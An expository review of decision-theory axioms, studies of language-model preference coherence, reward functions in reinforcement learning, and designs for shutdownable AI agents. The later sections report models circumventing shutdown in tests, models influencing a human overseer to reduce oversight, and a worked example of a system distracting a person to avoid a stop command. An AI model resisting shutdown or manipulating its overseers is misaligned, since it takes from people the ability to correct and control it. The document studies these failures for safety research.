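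To test expected utility, the researchers added lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its outcomes. The average error was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This was also true for lotteries with unstated probabilities, such as the result of an election, where the correlation between error and MMLU score was about −0.68. The finding is informative because the scale of these utilities comes from how reliably a model chooses between outcomes, and that scale need not match the model's attitude to gambles. But a smaller average error doesn't show that any model satisfies independence. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now.

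Nor does the trend show that exploitation makes models coherent. The experiment compared models of different sizes, and nobody had tried to pump them.

A common worry about such studies is that the answers depend on the wording. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these versions. But correlations between average utilities can stay high even if many close choices change.

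Later work suggests that wording isn't the only source of inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They varied the prompt and the order, and gave the options random labels. Even with the prompt and order fixed, the models' choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item would allow. In the moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

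Their test doesn't directly refute the formula in *Utility Engineering*, which lets the noise variance differ between outcomes. But no choice of variances can make a cycle like this one the model's most likely set of answers. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings. They found signs of this even for half-lives, which have a correct ranking, so some of the inconsistency may come from gaps in knowledge rather than conflicting values.

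*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found less support for that explanation. It tested models on 12 sets of moral vignettes, which varied in severity and presentation order. No model met a standard of transitivity on all 12 sets. A single ranking described most models' choices better than a mixture of rankings did, and the mixture did not fit any model's choices on a majority of the sets.

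Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. To test completeness, they let models answer "Indifferent" and checked whether the choice stayed the same when the options swapped places. To test continuity, they offered $20 for certain against a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5%. A model passed if it switched its choice only once.

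However, in the continuity and independence tests, the models were instructed to maximise their monetary gain. The results therefore show whether a model can follow that instruction, not whether its own preferences satisfy the axioms. Answers to even simple questions can be hard to interpret. Asked to choose between $20 (A) and $30 (B), one model reasoned that an AI has no preferences and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was "B".

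*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports nearly perfect completeness for most models, but also a bias towards certain positions when the options were almost identical. The models did worst on "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which concerns adding options to a menu, whereas the independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries.

Models are also inconsistent when they estimate other people's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments of a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. This matters for an agent that shops on somebody's behalf, but it isn't evidence about what the models themselves prefer.

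A money pump works only if the agent will give something up to get what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested something close to this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

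Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work models did for an outcome they ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. Their work did get worse when winning would fund something harmful, but their own rankings of the outcomes, however coherent, had no detectable effect on how well they worked.

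## From preferences to reward functions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which earns a numerical reward and moves the agent to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ usually makes later rewards count for less.

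Designers choose the rewards, so they need to know which goals rewards can express. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received step by step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that for this to be true, an agent's preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time.

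### Utilities for sequences of events

The outcomes are now whole sequences of events, such as tea, then a biscuit, then coffee. The four axioms give every sequence a utility, but they don't connect the utilities of sequences that share a part. We could still define the reward for an event as how much it raises the utility of the sequence so far. But as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out, that reward can depend on everything that happened before, so the agent might need to remember all of it to compute the reward.

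Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, therefore add an axiom called memorylessness. For any event e, and any lotteries p and q over what follows it,

e·p ≿ e·q if and only if p ≿ q,

where e·p means e and then p. The past never changes how the agent ranks possible futures.

This axiom and the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are enough to produce rewards. Let u be a linear utility function that gives the empty sequence 0, and let v(τ) be u(e·τ), the utility of e followed by τ. Like u, v is linear. By memorylessness, v also ranks the lotteries over futures exactly as u does. The uniqueness clause then implies that v is a positive affine transformation of u. If we write γ(e) for its multiplier and r(e) for its constant,

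u(e·τ) = r(e) + γ(e)u(τ), with γ(e) > 0.

Applying the formula repeatedly to a sequence e₁, e₂, e₃ gives

r(e₁) + γ(e₁)r(e₂) + γ(e₁)γ(e₂)r(e₃).

The agent now needs only two numbers for each event, a reward and a multiplier, instead of one number for every possible sequence of events. For example, burning one's tongue might have a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 0.5, so the burn halves the value of every later drink but doesn't change which drink is best.

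*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had already used the uniqueness clause to derive a formula of this kind from seven axioms. Its agent ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy rather than finished sequences, because a sequence in which the agent risked disaster but avoided it doesn't show how the agent would have coped.

### Fixed and variable discounts

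Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same discount for every event. Memorylessness doesn't require that, and it even allows multipliers above 1.

Pitis gives an example that no fixed discount fits. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100, and the agent can jump down a level but can't climb back. Suppose that jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 now and 70 after waiting one step. With a discount of 0.9, the reward for the extra step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 instead of 0. With the same discount, Pitis's utilities for the other routes imply −30 for staying on the high path, which ranks it below the middle one. A reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875 for each step along the middle path would fit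 both the 70 for waiting one step and the 0 for staying forever.

A fixed discount can still produce the right behaviour. Pitis proves that one can always choose rewards that give the best policy its correct value, but the same rewards may rank the inferior policies wrongly. This is a drawback because a trained agent often ends up with an inferior policy.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get a plain sum of rewards by replacing memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. It implies, among other things, that a coin flip between "e then τ" and nothing is as good as a coin flip between e alone and τ alone. By the formula above, r(e) + γ(e)u(τ) must then equal r(e) + u(τ), so γ(e) is 1.

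Bowling and colleagues cover both cases with an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference:

1/(1+γ(e)) e·p + γ(e)/(1+γ(e)) q ∼ 1/(1+γ(e)) e·q + γ(e)/(1+γ(e)) p.

This means p's advantage over q is γ(e) times as large after e as before. They require γ(e) to be between 0 and 1, and prove that the four axioms and this one hold exactly when the formula does. They also need an assumption about policies that run forever: one policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) leaves other ways of connecting rewards to preferences for future work.

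So the reward hypothesis is true of some goals and false of others. Someone who prefers coffee after tea but tea after coffee violates memorylessness. The usual fix is to include the last drink in the state. But if the state can include the entire past, any preferences that satisfy the four axioms have a reward function, and the hypothesis adds almost nothing to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The hypothesis is informative only if we limit what the state can contain.

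Other recent work changes the axioms to suit different agents. Many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for choosing its actions at random, which conflicts with independence. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids the conflict by applying independence only to randomness from outside the agent. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the past but requires that if one plan is at least as good as another whatever happens next, it is also at least as good now.

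### Rewards as lists

Shakerinava and colleagues repeat the derivation without continuity in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Utilities are then ranked lists of numbers, and with the uniqueness rule for lists, the same argument gives

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a list of rewards and the discount Γ(e) is now a lower triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. Events that end the sequence have a matrix of zeros instead. With two levels, the second entry of the utility is

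r₂(e) + Γ₂₁(e)u₁(τ) + Γ₂₂(e)u₂(τ),

so what happens later at the first level can affect the second level, but not the other way round.

That extra term has a clear purpose when one outcome is infinitely bad. Under the Safety First axiom, a catastrophe has utility (−1, 0), and every safe outcome has 0 as its first entry. Suppose an ordinary event e comes before a catastrophe. The result is still a catastrophe, so its utility must be (−1, 0) as well, whatever reward the agent collected on the way. If e comes before something safe, the first entry must stay at 0. These two requirements force r₁(e) = 0, Γ₁₁(e) = 1 and Γ₂₁(e) = r₂(e). Writing r(e) for the second-level reward and γ(e) for Γ₂₂(e), we get

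u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)).

For a lottery over futures, u₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, so 1 + u₁ is the probability of safety. The agent first maximises the probability of safety. Among equally safe options, it maximises expected reward, where rewards count only in sequences that end safely. u₁ has no discount, so a catastrophe in a hundred steps is as bad as one now.

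The paper illustrates this with an agent that has four steps to take. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Grey states are safe and give rewards, which are higher on the right. Suppose the states lie in a row, with green, red and blue in the middle, and each step in a grey state earns 1 on the left or 10 on the right, with no discounting.

| Start and direction | Risky steps | Grey steps | Expected utility |
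|---|---|---|---|
| Green, left | 1 | 3 | (−0.1, 2.7) |
| Green, right | 3 | 1 | (−0.271, 7.29) |
| Red, left | 2 | 2 | (−0.19, 1.62) |
| Red, right | 2 | 2 | (−0.19, 16.2) |

From green, the agent goes left and gives up the larger reward, because going right is more dangerous. From red, both directions are equally dangerous, so it goes right.

In this small world, an ordinary reward function with a finite penalty for catastrophe would lead to the same choices. Going left from green is better whenever the penalty exceeds 4.59/0.171, or about 27. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that simpler rewards may be enough when designers know the environment and it doesn't change. Lists are useful when the designer has to specify the goal before knowing the risks. They also raise the problem of risk, because any difference in safety, however small, overrides all rewards.

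### Policies that are best from every starting state

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states has a fixed, deterministic policy that is optimal wherever the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for lists of rewards. They first find the actions in each state that are optimal for the first reward in the list and remove all the others. Every remaining policy is equally good for the first reward, so they can treat what is left as a smaller MDP for the second reward, and so on down the list.

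The proof assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ(e) is below 1, which excludes the paper's safety model, where the first diagonal entry is 1. The gap looks repairable if a sequence that never reaches a catastrophe counts as safe. Suppose the agent only takes actions that keep its risk at the lowest achievable level. Its chance of a catastrophe within any finite number of steps can't exceed that level, so its total chance can't either. The rest of the proof then works as long as the second level has discounts below 1.

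Constrained MDPs are the more common way of handling safety. The agent maximises one expected reward while keeping expected total cost within a limit. Suppose a risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. An agent that always starts in the state with this choice should take the risky action half the time. If it starts there only half the time, and otherwise starts somewhere with no costs, it should take the risky action whenever it faces the choice. The best policy may therefore need to randomise, and it depends on the probabilities of the possible starting states.

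The difference arises because constrained MDPs violate independence as well as continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with an example in which each outcome has a reward and a safety score, and the expected safety score must not be negative. Let X have reward 1 and score −1, and let Y have reward 0 and score 1. An even chance of X or Y has an expected score of 0, so it is allowed, while X for certain is not. The agent therefore prefers the even chance. If each option is then mixed equally with Y, the even chance becomes a 25% chance of X, with an expected reward of 0.25. X for certain becomes a 50% chance of X, which is allowed and has an expected reward of 0.5. The agent now prefers this second mixture, and that reversal violates independence.

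Continuity fails if we add an outcome Z with reward 0 and score −1. The even chance of X or Y is better than an even chance of Y or Z, which is allowed but earns no reward. That is better than Z alone, which isn't allowed. But mixing any chance of Z, however small, into the even chance of X or Y makes the expected score negative, so the mixture is worse than the even chance of Y or Z.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses this result to argue against the reward hypothesis. Living things need to keep quantities such as body temperature within survivable limits, so their goals are more like "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget" than a sum to maximise. If such a goal is a limit on expected cost, no single reward maximised in expectation can represent it.

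### Do finitely many levels always suffice?

Shakerinava and colleagues state in their general theorem that the lists always have some finite length, and they attribute the same claim to Hausner. The claim is true when there are finitely many outcomes. But the outcomes here are sequences that can be arbitrarily long, so there are infinitely many of them even if there is only one kind of event. Hausner's general theorem then allows infinitely many levels.

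A counterexample needs only a single event e. Let n repetitions of e be worth

1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ⁻¹,

where x is infinitely large. To compare two lotteries, the agent looks at the highest power of x whose expected coefficients differ. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. They also satisfy memorylessness, because putting another e in front multiplies the utility by x and adds 1, which never changes the order.

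As with the endless sequence of better and better prizes, any chance of n + 1 repetitions is better than n repetitions for certain, and no level is the most important. No finite list can represent these preferences, so the theorem is false as stated. The recursive formula still holds, with r(e) = 1 and x as the multiplier, but multiplying by x moves every coefficient up a level, which no triangular matrix with a positive diagonal can do.

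The safety result still holds because Safety First produces the two levels directly. The paper's theorem for a fixed discount also holds if there are only m kinds of events. Every sequence's utility is then a weighted sum of the same m rewards, so m levels are enough. The general theorem needs the added assumption that the number of levels is finite.

### Learning with ranked rewards

Zoltán Gábor and colleagues proposed a learning algorithm for ranked rewards in 1998. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extended it to modern methods. For each reward, the paper's agent estimates how much every action will eventually earn. It keeps the actions whose estimate for the first reward is within a small tolerance of the best, then filters those by the second reward in the same way. Without a tolerance, the second reward would almost never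 affect the choice, because learned estimates are rarely exactly equal.

They prove that the algorithm finds an optimal policy under certain conditions, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference in true value between two actions. Taken literally, the condition on the tolerance rules out ties, but the second reward should matter only when there are ties. They presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference, which nobody knows in advance.

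If the tolerance is too large, the loss on the first reward can grow to the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, which is a hundred times the tolerance when γ is 0.99. Suppose the first reward is the chance of avoiding poison. An agent with a tolerance of 0.1% might accept that much extra risk at every decision to get a better drink, and after 100 decisions the total risk would be almost 10%. The tolerance allows the trade-offs that the ranking was supposed to exclude.

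Skalse and colleagues also developed a version that adjusts the policy directly, and tested both kinds on tasks with a safety cost. On a grid with unsafe squares, the version that estimates action values was the safest of all the algorithms but earned no reward. Two versions that adjust the policy earned the most, and were about as safe as most of the competing methods. In a simulated road junction with heavy traffic, every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, though the agents got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it is worrying in a system that is supposed to put safety first. Their algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training, only in the policy they eventually learn.

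Later methods work with gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy improves each reward fastest. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, look for a direction that respects the ranking, but warn that noisy gradient estimates may disrupt their algorithm. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that this method and Skalse's both need thresholds that users must tune by hand. Their method starts from the gradient for the lowest-ranked reward and finds the closest direction that, to a first approximation, doesn't reduce any higher-ranked reward. To keep training from stalling, it sometimes works only on the top few rewards.

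They tested it on a simulated map where the agent had to stay in bounds, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. After a million training steps, their method completed all three tasks, while the earlier methods reached the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. Without the periods of training on the top few rewards, their method failed too. These results are encouraging, but they all come from simple two-dimensional navigation.

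If the designers know how the environment works, they can compute a policy instead of learning one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this one level at a time, again with a small tolerance. In bandit problems, where actions have no effect on later states, *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) proves limits on how much reward the agent loses while learning. When there are no trade-offs between the m rewards, the limit grows with √m rather than with m, as it does for a method that combines the rewards into one number.

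Designers can also rank rules above rewards. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), one version of the agent first minimises its expected number of norm violations, then minimises non-compliance with the norms "defeated by the agent", and considers its ordinary reward last.

Some reward functions are called "lexicographic" in a different sense. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research ideas and scores each idea on nine yes-or-no criteria, five primary and four secondary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. An idea that meets all five primary criteria gets 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria gets 7. The second idea gets the higher reward even though the formula is supposed to put the primary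 criteria first.

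## Shutdown designs that give up an axiom

A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can usually achieve more that way. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't bring anyone coffee once it has been switched off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to build a system that lets people turn it off anyway. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One proposed design drops the continuity axiom to achieve this, and another drops completeness.

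Some language models have already resisted shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how they should shut themselves down. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the resistance may have reflected confusion about the instructions as much as any preference for staying on.

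### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves three theorems about agents that have preferences over whole runs, from start to shutdown, and over lotteries between runs.

In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose these options lead to shutdown with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 90%, and change nothing else. An agent that prefers to keep running then tries to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down tries to get it pressed. The proof uses transitivity and two conditions that follow from independence. It also assumes that the agent looks one step ahead, that its preferences between two lotteries don't depend on what else is available, and that it doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

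The second theorem shows that a useful agent with complete and transitive preferences will usually care whether it shuts down. Suppose an agent finds between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, because any improvement to one run breaks a tie. If it is indifferent between a short run with two facts and a long run with three, for instance, it must prefer a short run with three facts to that same long run.

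The third theorem is about patience and involves no probabilities. Suppose that the agent would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and that an extra step with no facts makes no difference to it. By transitivity, it prefers finding nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 facts now and then shutting down. So it will give up 50 facts to stay on for one more step. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to influence the button.

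Thorstad objects that the first theorem ignores conditional preferences. A dog may want to eat something it finds in the street and still drop it when its owner tells it to. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep running unless somebody asks it to stop, and could treat the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem shows AI systems will ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe. It doesn't address a system that obeys every request but acts beforehand to make requests less likely.

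None of the three theorems assumes continuity, so an agent can violate continuity and still satisfy all the conditions that lead it to interfere with the button.

### Obedience before everything else

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, put obedience strictly above the system's other tasks. In their model, a person has told the system either to shut down or to stay on, and each of the system's options specifies whether it shuts down and what it does about its task. They require that the system never disobey either instruction, and that its preferences about shutdown and about the task be independent.

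The independence requirement makes the utility a sum of a shutdown part and a task part. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the system can then obey both instructions only if the value of shutting down depends on the instruction. The simplest way to arrange this is a bonus γ for doing as told:

- If the system obeys, its utility is γ plus the value of the task.
- If it disobeys, its utility is the value of the task alone.

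The bonus γ has to exceed anything the system could gain by disobeying. If the system has one task worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. But if it can ignore a command to stop and go on to finish three tasks worth 10 each, disobeying is worth 30, so γ has to be above 30. If there is no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is always enough.

An infinite bonus for obedience fails differently, because it gives the system no reason to do good work. An obedient system would get ∞ + 10 for doing its task well and ∞ + 2 for doing it badly, and these are equal. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a list with two entries. The first is 1 if the system obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of its tasks. The system compares lists lexicographically, so no number of tasks makes up for disobedience, and among obedient options it still prefers better work.

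They recommend building the first level into the system instead of having it learn that level from people's choices. If the data omit what the person asked for, the system learns only whether people wanted shutdown more often than not. It will then tend to shut down, or to stay on, regardless of what it is told.

The argument for two levels assumes that the total value of the tasks has no limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a value of at most 10 per task, the total cannot exceed 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000, so a bonus of 1,001 outweighs any number of tasks. A designer who caps or discounts the value of the work can therefore get the same behaviour with real-valued utilities, at least when the system knows the result of each option.

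### Gambles and interference

The finite bonus and the list no longer lead to the same choices once the system is unsure whether it will succeed in obeying. Benavoli and colleagues leave this case out because in their model the system either shuts down or doesn't. In the single-task example with a bonus of 11, the system accepts an option that adds 5 to the task's value if the option's risk of disobeying is below 5/11, or about 45%. It accepts this risk even though it never disobeys when the results are certain. A larger finite bonus lowers the acceptable risk, but not to zero.

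If we take the expected value of each entry, a system with the two-level list refuses every such gamble, however small the risk. All strict priorities have this problem with risk. A command might get lost or a switch might jam, and checking the receiver once more makes this slightly less likely, so the system should keep checking and never start work.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise that a rule like "do not kill", given strict priority, could stop a robot from ever driving. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle, because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. Those preparations make shutdown safer, but they don't make obedience certain, and a robot that gives strict priority to obeying will respond to any difference in the probability of obedience.

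A more serious problem is that the system can influence whether the command is given. Suppose the system always obeys, and it gets 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it has to stop.

| Option | Chance of a command to stop | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 50% | (1, 5) |
| Distract the person | 10% | (1, 9) |

The first entries are equal, so the second entries determine the choice, and the system distracts the person without ever disobeying anyone. It satisfies every condition of Thornley's first theorem and behaves as the theorem predicts. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they left out time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

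When obedience is imperfect, the top level can itself give the system a reason to interfere. Suppose shutting down works 99.9% of the time and staying on always works. If leaving the person alone gives a 99.95% chance of obedience and distracting them gives 99.99%, the system has an overriding reason to prevent the command. If staying on is less reliable than shutting down, the system has an overriding reason to get itself shut down.

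The designer could add a ban on interference to the top level. Thornley worries that if an agent is trained to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, the aversion might be too weak to resist a great enough opportunity, or too narrow to cover methods that nobody thought of in training. Strict priority would fix the weakness, but it wouldn't help the system recognise misleading arguments, decoy buttons or deals with other agents as interference. Pleasing a user with good work also makes them less likely to shut the system down, so the ban has to rule out manipulating people without ruling out satisfying them.

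### Forced answers

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that AI systems need to represent people's incomplete preferences. Their argument builds on a game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a system's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it isn't told what they are. The system can act on its own proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who approves the proposal or switches the system off.

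If the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the system is certain what they want, deferring only adds a chance of error, so the system never defers. A system that is uncertain what the person wants may still defer, because the person's answer contains information the system lacks.

Developers often train systems on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say that they can't compare the answers. Suppose the drinker with two utility functions has to choose between tea and coffee. One function puts tea ahead by 0.5, and the other puts coffee ahead by 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues assume that people settle such conflicts by taking a weighted average of the functions, with weights that vary from one occasion to the next. If the weight on the first function averages 0.6 with a standard deviation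 of 0.1, the drinker picks tea about 84% of the time.

A system that assumes a single utility function will treat the 16% as mistakes. But the drinker is not careless and would never choose milk over tea or coffee, because both functions rank milk last. If the system is also certain of its estimate, it concludes that the drinker's approval is unreliable and stops asking for it. Letting people say that options are incomparable removes the apparent mistakes.

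This is a good reason to collect better data, but Benavoli and colleagues go too far in calling current alignment methods "flawed from the start", because the argument applies only when the system is both wrong about the drinker and certain of its estimate. Their solution is also weaker than it first appears. They prove that once the system represents both utility functions, deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting alone. But when the person can't compare the proposal with doing nothing, acting alone may be no worse than deferring.

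### No preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes making the agent's own preferences incomplete by training it to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a whole run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer five paperclips to four if both runs last an hour, but has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run.

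Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random. A POST-agent's lack of preference is more extreme than the drinker's between tea and coffee, since no number of paperclips makes it prefer a run of one length to a run of another.

Thornley argues that an agent choosing at random between lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because capable agents will never be certain how long a run will last. Even when an agent lets people turn it off, there is a small chance that it keeps running, so resisting and allowing shutdown both give some probability to every length. The agent is then choosing between lotteries over the same lengths, and POST allows it to prefer one to the other.

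To get the right preference, Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference between lengths shouldn't give anything up to make one length more likely. Similarly, if you have no preference among the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel, you wouldn't pay a dollar to make one flavour more likely. The resulting property, which Thornley calls Neutrality, is that the agent chooses one lottery over another if it is at least as good given each possible length and better given at least one.

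In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip.

| Option | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown always gives one more paperclip, and so allows it. This works even though nobody wanted the agent to care about paperclips. Thornley therefore presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

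Neutrality doesn't rank two lotteries if each is better at a different length. With further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger property, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utility given each length and ignores how likely the lengths are. The agent then behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown. In the example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

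### Independence goes too

Thornley's agents also have to violate independence. Consider two lotteries over short and long runs:

- X gives a short run with two paperclips (25%), a short run with one paperclip (25%) or a long run with 100 paperclips (50%).
- Y gives a short run with one paperclip (25%) or a long run with 100 paperclips (75%).

Lotteries X and Y share a 25% chance of a short run with one paperclip and a 50% chance of a long run. In the remaining 25%, X gives a short run with two paperclips and Y gives a long run with 100. A neutral agent chooses X, because X is better if the run is short and equally good if it is long. By independence, the agent would then have to prefer two paperclips and an early shutdown to 100 paperclips and a late one, but POST rules out any preference between those two runs.

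If the agent kept independence and dropped only completeness, a set of utility functions would describe it. Some would rank long runs above short ones by any margin we like, and others would rank short runs higher. Some functions would therefore rank resisting shutdown above allowing it, while others would rank it below, and the agent might choose either option. Neutrality makes the agent reliably allow shutdown, but it is incompatible with independence. Thornley notes that POST-agents' preferences are complete in deployment, where every option gives some probability to every run length. They violate independence there instead.

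Thornley expects these agents to avoid money pumps through resolute choice, by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Training and experiments

In an ordinary MDP, some optimal policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so standard training gives an agent no reason to choose lengths at random. Thornley and four colleagues therefore designed a reward that falls when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent plays the same small world many times without remembering its earlier runs. On the i-th run, a coin worth c earns

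λᵉ × c/m, where e = a − (i − 1)/k.

Here λ is between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run four times in a row. On the fifth run, the multiplier is 0.9², or 0.81, for another long run and 0.9⁻², or about 1.23, for a short one. An agent that remembers its earlier runs could alternate between lengths, but one that doesn't does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as possible in either case.

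The first test used a single grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new grids. The agents collected coins on grids of up to 25 squares and could delay shutdown by stepping on a button. The researchers trained them on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task.

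They scored agents on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collected given the length it chose, and neutrality is the entropy of its choice between lengths. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length.

| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
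| PPO | New | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | New | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama | New | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The new reward made the grid agents more useful on unfamiliar grids, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that random choices kept the agents from memorising the training grids. A neutrality score of about 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that chooses one length 79% of the time scores nearly the same.

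Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 scenarios in which they could earn more by influencing a human overseer, though this would reduce oversight. The model with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the model with the new reward 47% of the time. This is an improvement, but a model choosing at random would do about as well. Thornley's theory predicts that a capable agent will reliably allow shutdown when resisting would require giving something up, and this model didn't reliably preserve oversight. The researchers haven't yet tested whether agents trained this way satisfy Neutrality+ when the results of their actions are uncertain.

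### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not reflect a loss of performance. Suppose an agent has two steps by default and can press a button to get three more, which would let it collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button every time. A neutral agent presses it half the time, yet gets the maximum usefulness score because it does as well as possible in the time it has. If the longer run offered a thousand coins instead, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time.

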